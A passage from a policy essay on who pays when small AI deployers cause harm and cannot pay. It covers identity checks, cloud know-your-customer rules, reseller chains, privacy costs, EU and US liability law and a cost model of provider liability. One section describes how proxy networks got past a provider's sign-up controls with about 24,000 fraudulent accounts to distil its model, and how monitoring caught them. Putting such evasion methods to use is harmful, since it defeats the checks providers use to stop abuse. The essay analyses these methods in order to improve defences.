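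Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the government relaxed the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government had already let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted cyber-defence partners. Customers the provider has already vetted are easier to let back in, which gives honest businesses some reason to accept the checks.

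### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The best public test of a model provider's account controls involves rival AI developers, not short-lived deployers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories were allegedly practising distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbade it here, and the laboratories were not supposed to have access to Claude at all.

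| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that connected the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Account data that led to specific researchers; accounts also shared payment methods and timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account data, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

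The laboratories bought access from proxy services, so they did not have to open these accounts themselves. The services resell Claude and other models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

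Sign-up controls evidently failed on a large scale, and monitoring did much better. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look strange for a busy customer. A single request could look harmless too. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. A provider that reviewed each account separately could easily have missed the pattern.

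How quickly Anthropic reacted is harder to judge. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But that campaign was by far the largest of the three, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many of the 13 million exchanges took place before it noticed, or how long any of the campaigns lasted. MiniMax moved quickly when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, redirecting nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

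A provider can suspend an account in moments and still take a long time to get rid of the customer. These resellers already had thousands of spare accounts open, whereas One Owl Telecom's owners had to form a new company and file new papers each time they wanted to return to the phone network.

Bans might hurt a small deployer, such as a firm selling cloned voices to fraudsters, more than an operator with 20,000 accounts, because the small firm could not afford that many. It would also produce far less traffic, so it would be harder to find by looking for unusual volume, but a request to imitate a bank's security department may be suspicious in itself.

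Anthropic responded by improving its detection tools and tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that resellers had exploited most. Verifying more users at sign-up would probably have helped. If each person could verify only one account, a network of 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 identities. Criminals can steal or rent identities, but this costs money and increases the number of people who might expose them.

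Anthropic also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. Some of these businesses had already seen the same actors on their own platforms and helped Anthropic identify them. Indicators such as internet addresses are useful during a campaign, but an operator can change them. A shared list of banned people and companies would stay useful for longer, but errors in it would do more harm. OpenAI does not manually override its verification results or give further details about a decision. That is tolerable when the customer can go to a competitor, but if every competitor relied on the same result, the customer would need a right of appeal.

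### A proposal to check the largest customers

Cloud companies rent out the computers on which people train and run AI models, so they could check the identities of customers who never open an account with a model provider. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these checks for the most powerful systems in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking and added a threshold based on the amount of computation a customer uses.

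Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total computation without looking at its data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold for checks at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. The cloud company would get a warning when a customer reached perhaps 50% of the threshold and another at 80%, and would cut off access at the threshold if the customer had not passed its checks.

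The checks would cover a corporate customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and the purpose of its work. The cloud company would compare the answers with government registers, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers. It would also look for customers who split a large project into several small ones. Bank customers split cash transactions in the same way after banks had to report those above $10,000, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime.

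This scheme would never detect a typical judgment-proof deployer. The voice-cloning firm in the earlier example has $100,000, while Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. They were concerned with dangerous new models and deliberately left out the computing used to run finished ones. They did suggest that the government could combine their scheme with lighter checks on all cloud customers, and those checks would matter more for judgment-proof deployers.

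Egan and Heim also hoped that the federal register of beneficial owners would make it harder to hide behind shell companies, but American companies no longer have to report to it.

### The Commerce Department's unfinished rule

The lighter checks nearly became law. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Three months later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

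The draft concerns "infrastructure as a service", which means renting servers, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Before opening an account, a US cloud company would have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rule would not apply any further. Otherwise the company would collect and verify:

- the customer's name, address and place of formation;
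- the names of everyone who held at least 25% of it or had substantial control;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address, a phone number and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account.

The cloud company would have to keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, while banks keep theirs for five years. Two years may be too short, since the government has five years just to sue over an unpaid FCC fine.

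The draft works well against American shell companies with foreign owners. A foreigner who forms a company in Delaware now escapes the federal ownership register, but would not have escaped this check, because the cloud company would have had to ask about a customer's owners as well as the customer. The draft would cover the siblings in Minsk who allegedly run ClothOff if they rented American servers. It would not cover Kramer, or Briver, the New Mexico company that settled with San Francisco over two nudify sites, unless Briver had a foreign owner.

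The definition also seems to exclude most access to models through an API, because API customers use the provider's software rather than installing their own. A model provider could be a cloud company's customer, but the check would then identify the provider, not the deployer.

Cloud companies objected to parts of the plan. Their trade association, i2Coalition, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the companies should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about AI models when deciding what to report. This would cost little, but Lingo did much the same when it accepted a signed form from Life Corporation and then vouched for Kramer's calls. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) noted that cloud companies would have trouble verifying some of the information themselves, such as how a customer tests its models.

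A company could avoid the identity checks by persuading the department that it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. That exemption is reasonable, given that Anthropic's monitoring found what sign-up had missed. But a company that monitored accounts without keeping identity records could stop an account and still leave investigators with no one to pursue. The exemption might also favour large cloud companies, which can afford the staff to design such a programme.

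Allison and Triolo reported that the department was aiming for a final rule by the end of 2024. It didn't produce one. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training, but he left his own order on customer checks in place. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed, and no final version appears to exist as of early December 2026.

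### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has regulated a narrower group of customers. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced an export control meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country. The control took effect on November 19.

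The BIS interim final rule requires a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there. An operator must find out who owns its large customers to know whether it needs a licence, so in practice the rule creates a know-your-customer (KYC) duty.

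This is a legally binding ownership check, but it covers nationality and large amounts of computing, not whether a customer is honest or could pay for the harm it causes. No federal law appears to require model providers to verify their ordinary business customers, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks remain mostly voluntary.

Even a legal duty might do little without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade while regulators did nothing. Reporting rose sharply after a single penalty of $500,000 against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

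### Resellers

A reseller can pass every identity check and still hide the customer the provider needs to identify. The checks confirm that the reseller's company exists, its owner has a passport and its payments clear. The proxy services that supplied Claude broke Anthropic's rules, but lawful resellers cause a similar problem because the provider sees only one account, which may serve thousands of users.

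| Rule or practice | How it deals with resellers |
|---|---|
| Model providers' own checks | They identify the account holder; monitoring may reveal that others are using the account |
| Egan and Heim's proposal | The cloud company investigates those to whom a customer sublets, where relevant |
| Commerce's 2024 draft | Foreign resellers must run the same customer checks as the cloud company |
| November 2026 rule | It covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company, which presumably includes some sales through a middleman |

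The 2024 draft has the most detailed rules on resellers. A cloud company would have to make sure that each foreign reseller had a written identification programme, and give the department a copy within ten days of a request. If the company had evidence that a reseller was not following its programme, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers would count as cloud companies and have their own duties, but they could adopt the identification programme of the company whose servers they resold.

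Thirty days is a long time for a service that can place thousands of calls in an hour. It should be the longest a cloud company can tolerate a careless reseller, and a campaign already under way should not be given that time to continue. A provider's own terms will usually let it suspend the account immediately.

Identity checks can also fail when access passes through a chain of resellers, because each may check only the next one. Something like the phone industry's traceback could work for AI if every reseller had to keep customer records and answer promptly when asked. The proxy networks would presumably refuse, but a provider could then cut them off for refusing.

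### Who should check the deployer's customers?

Even when a model provider sells directly to a company and verifies the company and its owners, the check doesn't cover the company's customers. If the company runs a voice-cloning service, for example, the provider learns nothing about a fraudster who later signs up for it. In the Biden case, Kramer hired the magician who made the recording, and the magician was ElevenLabs' customer.

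Intelligence Briefing suggests that the company selling the final product should check its users and pass the result to the model provider. Otherwise a shopper who used a retailer's chatbot might have to show a passport to an AI company they had never dealt with. This makes sense because the deployer already has a reason to collect its customers' details and can see what they are trying to do. But a dishonest deployer can't be trusted to do these checks.

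The provider could reduce that risk by requiring deployers in risky businesses to keep identity records, then asking for a sample and comparing it with the activity on the account. A deployer could also attach a code to each request that identifies the user without revealing their name. The provider could then tell the deployer to stop serving an abusive user, and close the whole account if the abuse continued under a series of new codes. OpenAI's API already accepts such identifiers.

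Like a register of deployers, these checks seem worthwhile only for a narrow group of services, such as those that clone voices for calling campaigns. The deployer should do the checks, and the provider should have to verify who owns the deployer and test whether it actually does them.

Even this arrangement would probably not have stopped the Biden calls, because nobody would have had a reason to refuse Kramer without reading the script.

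### Privacy, mistakes and cost

Identity checks create new collections of sensitive data. Geudens, in *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, argues that governments compel people to hand over the information that security experts tell them to protect. (AML stands for anti-money laundering.) The article's main example is the November 2026 theft of data on about 1.2 million people in Flanders from a company that served municipal recycling centres. This shows only that thieves can reach large stores of personal data, since the stolen database was not a KYC database. In a closer example, the messaging service Discord disclosed in October 2025 that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, many of them collected from people appealing decisions about their age.

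Persona, an identity-checking company, stores the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic says it does not use this data to train its models. Storing the documents separately from users' conversations should limit what a thief could get from one break-in. But if many AI companies use the same few identity-checking firms, each of those firms becomes a more attractive target.

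AI conversations can also be far more revealing than a list of phone calls. Some people will avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem if they think the question is linked to their ID. This is a strong argument against requiring ID from every consumer. The argument is weaker for companies that buy access in bulk to sell a service to the public, since they already give their names to banks and tax offices.

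Other people have no suitable document. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people lack official identification. Most of them are probably not building AI products, but the requirements also exclude people with expired passports, digital-only IDs or papers from countries that a provider does not support. Allowing other proof, such as a bank's confirmation or an in-person check, would help some of these people but cost more.

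Errors fall hardest on small businesses, which have no one at the provider to contact. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an independent developer reported completing the ID and selfie steps, seeing a success message, and then finding the application rejected with no chance to retry. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates why a provider that requires verification should offer a human review.

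Identity checks could be expensive if governments copied all of banking's rules. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Their own scheme would cost much less because it covers so few customers. Small deployers should be able to afford a one-time check of a company and its owners, but verifying every user could cost some of them more than they earn. This is another reason to require user verification only for risky services.

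### Forged papers and laxer providers

AI has also made documents easier to fake. A Ukrainian developer ran OnlyFake, a website that used AI to produce false IDs. In June 2026, a Manhattan federal judge decided that the year he had already spent in jail was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse scans and screenshots and may ask for a live selfie, which should stop the crudest fakes. Checking documents against government records would be better, where the law allows it, because forging a passport does not create a matching entry in the issuing country's files.

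Some forgeries and many hired fronts will still get through, so a provider should not relax its monitoring after a customer passes the check. Even a false identity record may be useful, because if the same photo, payment card or address appears behind several accounts, the provider can close them together.

Egan and Heim warned that strict American rules could push some customers towards countries with looser ones. They wanted the United States to agree on common standards with its allies. Allison and Triolo expected resistance, because some foreign governments already disliked depending on American cloud companies and might use the checks to justify supporting local rivals.

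Losing access to a leading provider is a serious penalty for customers who need its stronger models. The laboratories that Anthropic accused went to great trouble to keep using Claude, presumably because weaker models would not have served their purpose. The penalty matters less to customers with alternatives. A robocaller who wants a passable imitation of a politician can choose among several voice tools, and the operator of a nudify site can download an open-weight model without opening an account.

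## Should the model provider pay when the deployer cannot?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's identity checks are mostly voluntary, so a model provider that skips them may lose nothing when a customer harms somebody and then disappears. The law could make providers pay some of the damages to give them a stronger reason to check. European product law is about to do this in certain cases. American law rarely does, and a prominent Senate bill on AI liability mainly addresses cases where the developer, rather than the deployer, cannot pay.

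### When a model counts as a component

The EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Injured people must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to show that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, and DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

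A small company that builds a service on someone else's model would usually be the manufacturer of that service, and the model would be a component. A component is any physical or digital item built into a product or connected to it. This includes digital services that the product needs to work, so even a model that stays on its maker's servers could qualify.

The model provider is liable if its model made the service defective and the deployer built the model into the service or agreed to its inclusion. The victim can then claim the full amount from either business. If the deployer is bankrupt, the provider pays everything, and its right to recover a share from the deployer is worthless. The provider cannot avoid this liability by contract, or reduce it because a third party also contributed to the harm.

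The directive also names substitutes for a manufacturer that victims cannot reach.

| Problem with the manufacturer | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|
| It is outside the EU | The importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative; failing those, a company that stores and ships the product |
| Nobody can identify a liable firm in the EU | A distributor that does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request; sometimes an online marketplace |
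| It is insolvent or no longer exists | Nobody automatically, though countries may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money |

These substitutes work better for physical goods than for software such as a nudify app. Software needs no warehouse, so there may be no warehouse operator to sue, and an online marketplace can be liable only if it led consumers to believe that it was the seller or controlled the seller. When the company has dissolved, the component rule is the most useful part of the directive because it can give claimants a solvent defendant to sue.

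But the rule will not help most of the victims in the earlier cases. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. It seems to exclude purely financial losses, such as those of a pensioner who sends their savings to a scammer using a cloned voice. A teenager who becomes ill after classmates share a fake nude might have a claim, but the model's maker has a defence if the defect lay in the design of the deployer's product. The maker of a general image model could probably use that defence, because an app that makes fake nudes of strangers works as its operator designed it.

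The directive is better suited to accidents. If a start-up closed after its medical chatbot gave dangerous advice because of a fault in the underlying model, the patient could sue the model's maker. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the patient knows, or should know, which business is liable.

### What the EU's other AI rules add

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. The "provider" of an AI system is the company that sells it under its own name, so a small voice-cloning business is the provider of its service even if another company made the underlying model. The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties to document it and to tell businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. If the finished system counts as high-risk, its provider has most of the duties, but businesses that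 use it must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep logs.

The EU has begun enforcing the AI Act, but the more consequential rules for high-risk systems are still to come, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation and does not make a model's maker pay a bankrupt customer's fine. The Act can help victims indirectly, because under the product liability directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

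A third law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Victims of financial loss therefore have to rely on each country's own negligence law. Even the directive would only have helped them prove that the provider itself was at fault, and would not have made a careful provider cover a customer's unpaid debts.

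### Three Supreme Court decisions on helping a wrongdoer

An American victim could argue that the model provider aided and abetted the deployer's fraud. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have made such claims difficult, and a third has narrowed a similar claim in copyright law.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of a terrorist attack sued social media companies that had allegedly known ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies because they had treated ISIS like their billion other users and had given it no special help. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers who sold to drug cartels. The Court accepted that some dealers broke the law and that the manufacturers knew it (opinion reproduced in large part in the Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects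 Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). But it rejected the suit because Mexico had not identified those dealers, and the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who then sold to the dealers. A model provider whose model reaches a fraudster through a reseller could make much the same defence.

The Court contrasted these cases with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy had supplied morphine to a small-town doctor. He bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, while an average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his biggest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A model provider would closely resemble that pharmacy if it offered bulk discounts to an account that police had already linked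 to scam calls.

The most recent decision is a copyright case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices about illegal file sharing in roughly two years, during which Cox cut off 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the finding of contributory liability behind the award. It held that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough.

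The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that the decision will make it harder to hold AI companies liable for users' copyright infringement. The decision does not settle cases about fraud or fake nudes. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason, which may matter more in those cases. Cox knew which connections people had used to share music, but not which person in a house or dormitory had done it. She would have left room for liability when a company is practically certain that a specific customer will commit a wrong and serves that customer anyway.

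A model provider can know far more than Cox did because it has account records and logs. If it links an account to a fraud and keeps serving that account, a court might infer that it meant to help. Unfortunately, under this approach, a provider that never looks at its logs faces less legal risk than one that looks and reacts slowly.

### Negligence

A provider that never checks how its model is used could still be liable for negligence, because the test is what a reasonable company would have done. None of the three decisions rules out such a claim against an AI company. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a federal statute protects gun makers from ordinary negligence claims over the misuse of their guns. Congress has passed no similar law for model providers. It is less settled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model produced the words or the voice.

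Courts hesitate to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime. They make exceptions, such as for someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk driver, but these usually require warning signs about a particular person. In a case like Kramer's, a victim would have to show what ElevenLabs should have noticed in the script and that acting on it would have prevented the calls.

According to Axios, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while norms about reasonable practice are still forming. Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls anyway, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, with qualifications, as the standard for developing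 and releasing foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on.

A provider could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were equally lax. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a case about a vessel without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found it careless because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. If voice-cloning companies generally skipped a cheap check on their customers, a court could likewise find the whole industry careless.

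Curl and Rozenshtein point to a California law, AB 316, that stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The law doesn't settle how the provider and the deployer should divide the damages.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September 2025, and BillTrack50's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act* (2025), lists it as still in committee. The bill would let individuals, states and the federal government sue a developer that designed an AI system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. A developer would also be strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, so the bill would cover scam victims whom the EU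 directive seems to leave out.

One section deals directly with defendants who cannot pay. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer can be made to pay whatever the developer would have owed. This would help someone whom a hospital harmed with software from a failed start-up. But the section doesn't make the developer pay when the deployer is insolvent, so it would not help victims in the cases discussed here.

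If the model provider and the deployer were both at fault, the bill would make each liable only for the portion of the harm that its own conduct caused. A victim could then collect the provider's share and still go uncompensated for the deployer's.

### The case for making the provider pay

A large model provider usually has money, an address and a business it wants to keep, so a court can make it pay. More important, before anyone is hurt, it can refuse a customer, demand better safeguards, charge more for a risky use or change the model. Redesign is especially efficient because one change affects every customer. ElevenLabs, for example, blocked the voices of hundreds of politicians and celebrities without having to work out which users were dishonest.

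Competition gives a provider too little reason to do any of this for people who are not its customers. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that users can leave a company whose product harms them, but outside victims have no such leverage. The people who received the fake Biden calls, for example, were not ElevenLabs' customers, so they could not put pressure on the company by cancelling subscriptions.

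Provider liability also addresses a common objection to voluntary safeguards, that a rejected customer will go to a competitor. If every provider within the law's reach faced the same liability, the competitor would have the same reason to refuse the customer. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contribute to the harm.

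Liability may also adapt to new dangers faster than a list of rules. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gabriel Weil argues that a developer's liability would grow with the risks it creates, without new legislation. A catastrophe could bankrupt even a large developer, making it judgment-proof too, so Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages in smaller incidents to make developers pay for the risk of a larger one. This problem matters less for a voice-clone scam, whose cost a major provider could easily afford.

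### The case against

The provider may be unable to recognise the misuse. A cloned voice saying "I've had an accident and I need money" could be part of a scam, a radio play or a bank's training course on fraud. The provider sees the sentence, but only the deployer and its customer know who will hear it.

*Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues that designing a product to withstand users' mistakes is often efficient, because one change saves everyone from having to be constantly careful. Designing it to withstand malice is often inefficient, it argues, because a wrongdoer can study the safeguard and find a way around it, whereas refraining from fraud takes no effort. The distinction is sound, but the ease of refraining doesn't protect victims when the user has already decided to commit fraud and no penalty will reach them. How hard the safeguard is to get around also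 matters. Blocking a president's voice is much easier than working out whether an anonymous voice will be used to deceive someone.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a similar argument about securities law. The argument is that a brokerage using a general AI model can prevent violations more cheaply than the model's maker can, partly because the brokerage has a compliance department. This seems right for a brokerage with a licence and money to lose, but less so for a three-week-old calling company with no compliance department.

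A more serious worry is that provider liability would hurt honest customers. A company that might owe $1,900,000 for a customer who pays $50 a month will want to read more of that customer's traffic, or will refuse to deal with new businesses at all. Large deployers could offer audited accounts and insurance, but a student with a good idea could offer neither. The provider would lose only a few hundred dollars in sales by refusing the student, so it would have little reason to investigate carefully first, even though the student might lose a business.

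Provider liability could also let the deployer off too lightly. If victims could sue a rich provider, few would pursue whoever ran the scam. Business owners might also keep less money in their companies, knowing the provider would cover the shortfall. Residual liability limits this problem because the deployer has to lose its own assets first, but the provider would still need to assess how much each risky customer could pay.

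### Gatekeepers and least-cost avoiders

Both sides of this argument draw on older legal theory. *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the law professor Reinier Kraakman, examines when the law should punish people who fail to prevent someone else's misconduct. A gatekeeper is a private party that can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate, like an accountant who will not certify false accounts. Some gatekeepers turn wrongdoers away at the outset and others supervise them throughout a continuing relationship, but a model provider can do both.

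Kraakman sets four conditions for this kind of liability to work:

- Ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
- Gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to intervene.
- They can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer would prefer another supplier.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Judgment-proof deployers clearly satisfy the first condition. The second is usually satisfied, although bad publicity can make a provider act quickly, as it apparently did after the Biden calls. The case for the third is weakest, because a fraudster can try several companies and then download a free model. Whether the fourth is satisfied depends heavily on the service. A company that sells only voice cloning can look for a few recognisable kinds of abuse, but a general chatbot can help with almost any wrong that involves writing.

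Curl and Rozenshtein start from the principle that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. They suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as false statements by a chatbot, and that the end user may be best placed to prevent intentional misuse. For material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, they think it may be appropriate to make everyone in the production chain liable for the whole harm. They acknowledge that people will disagree about who the least-cost avoider is in a particular case.

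A judgment-proof deployer is often the least-cost avoider, since it can prevent a scam by not running it. But liability will not deter a deployer that has nothing to lose. It seems better to look for the least-cost avoider among the parties the law can influence. That will often be the model provider, but it could also be a phone carrier or payment company. The earlier research on spam suggests that the payment company is sometimes the better choice.

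### What residual liability would cost

Suppose a model provider has 1,000 business customers. Ten of them resemble the voice-cloning firm in the earlier example. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of causing $2,000,000 of harm in a year and has $100,000 in assets. The other 990 are harmless, and the provider can't tell which customers are which.

On average, one of the ten will cause harm each year. That firm can pay $100,000, which leaves $1,900,000 unpaid. If the provider had to pay the rest, its expected cost would be $1,900,000 a year, or $1,900 for each of its 1,000 customers. Raising everyone's price by $1,900 would cover this cost, but the 990 harmless customers would pay $1,881,000 of it.

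Suppose the provider could halve the risk by screening all its customers. Its expected bill would fall by $950,000, so screening would be worthwhile at $500 a customer, or $500,000 in total. At $1,000 a customer, screening would cost $1,000,000, and the provider would rather pay the damages. Society would break even at that price, because screening would prevent $1,000,000 of expected harm. The provider's incentive therefore falls short of the right one by only the $50,000 that the deployers would have paid themselves.

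A provider that could identify the ten risky firms would do much better. The $60,000 precaution from the earlier example cuts a firm's chance of causing harm from 10% to 2%, and so would reduce the provider's expected bill for that firm by $152,000. The provider could buy the precaution for the firm and still save $92,000. More realistically, it would make the firm take the precaution and charge it $38,000 for the remaining risk. The precaution, the charge and the firm's own expected loss of $2,000 add up to $100,000, which is what a carefully run service costs society, and a firm that could not earn that much would not launch.

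Partial information could lead to a worse result. If the provider knows only that all ten risky firms are among its 100 newest voice customers, the expected bill for that group is $19,000 per firm. If each firm earns the provider $2,000 a year, the provider will probably drop all 100, including 90 that would never have hurt anyone. A better screen would help those 90, but the provider would pay for it only if keeping them was worth more than the screen cost.

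All these figures hold only if victims can trace the harm to the provider's customer. If they succeed only a quarter of the time, the provider's expected bill falls to $475,000, and screening at $500 a customer saves the provider less than $240,000. Provider liability therefore depends on the same marks or logs that a register of deployers would need.

### Choosing a rule

The table uses the same example to compare the main ways of writing such a law. The last row assumes ten providers with identical customers and counts only the losses caused by one provider's own customers.

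| Rule | Provider's expected cost without screening | Expected cost with screening at $500 a customer | Does it screen? | Loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provider liability | $0 | $500,000 | No | $1,900,000 |
| Strict or residual liability | $1,900,000 | $1,450,000 | Yes | $0 |
| Negligence, or a safe harbour for screening | $1,900,000 | $500,000 | Yes | $950,000 |
| Unpaid losses shared equally by ten providers | $190,000 | $595,000 | No | $0 |

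Strict and residual liability cost the provider the same in the table, on the assumption that the provider recovers $100,000 from the deployer under strict liability. In practice, the choice determines who has to try to collect from the deployer. Victims can claim directly from the provider under strict liability, but under residual liability they must first show that the deployer cannot pay, and Linda Cook's attempt to find assets in a dissolved gasket company took more than three years. A workable law would let victims claim from the provider once a default judgment had gone unpaid for a short time, perhaps 60 days.

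A negligence rule is fairer to a provider that did everything reasonable, but it leaves victims with the losses that good screening misses. It also requires a court to decide afterwards how much screening was reasonable. The provider might argue that it should not pay for harm that screening would have missed anyway. Even if a court accepted this, the provider's expected cost without screening would be $950,000, so it would still screen.

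A safe harbour would settle that question in advance by protecting providers from liability if they carry out specified checks. It would answer the objection in Lingo's case that nobody had written the standard down. But providers might complete the listed steps and ignore everything else. Resellers got thousands of fraudulent accounts past Anthropic's sign-up controls, so the list would have to include monitoring and quick action on complaints, and regulators would have to keep updating it.

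A safe harbour also gives companies little reason to comply unless they would otherwise risk liability. American copyright law protects internet companies that have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In her separate opinion in Cox, Sotomayor objected that the majority had made this protection obsolete, because companies that ignored infringement no longer faced a realistic risk of liability. A safe harbour for model providers would have the same weakness under current American law. California's AB 621 avoids this problem for deepfake pornography, because a supplier that misses the law's 30-day deadline can be liable.

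*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI company causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, the other leading companies should cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman expects this to make companies watch each other more closely and share safety tools. The proposal is based on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer.

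This proposal concerns developers that cannot pay for a disaster, so it applies to small deployers only by analogy. Copying it carelessly could leave providers with little incentive to screen. In the table, with ten equal shares, a provider that spent $500,000 on screening would save itself only $95,000. As a safeguard, Friedman prefers making the responsible company exhaust its own money before the others pay. For small deployers, this would mean the deployer pays first, then its model provider, and the industry only if both fall short.

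An industry fund would be most useful for victims who cannot discover which company's model harmed them. In Britain, motor insurers already fund a similar body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. California's Supreme Court reached a comparable result in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman harmed by a drug her mother took in pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let her sue several manufacturers, each liable in proportion to its market share.

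Combining these rules seems better than using any one of them alone. A provider that skipped the required checks would owe the whole unpaid loss. A provider that did the checks would contribute to a fund for victims who were still uncompensated, and would contribute more if its customers kept causing harm. Like a register of deployers, the combined rule would make sense first for narrow, risky services such as voice cloning for calling campaigns.

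### Open-weight models

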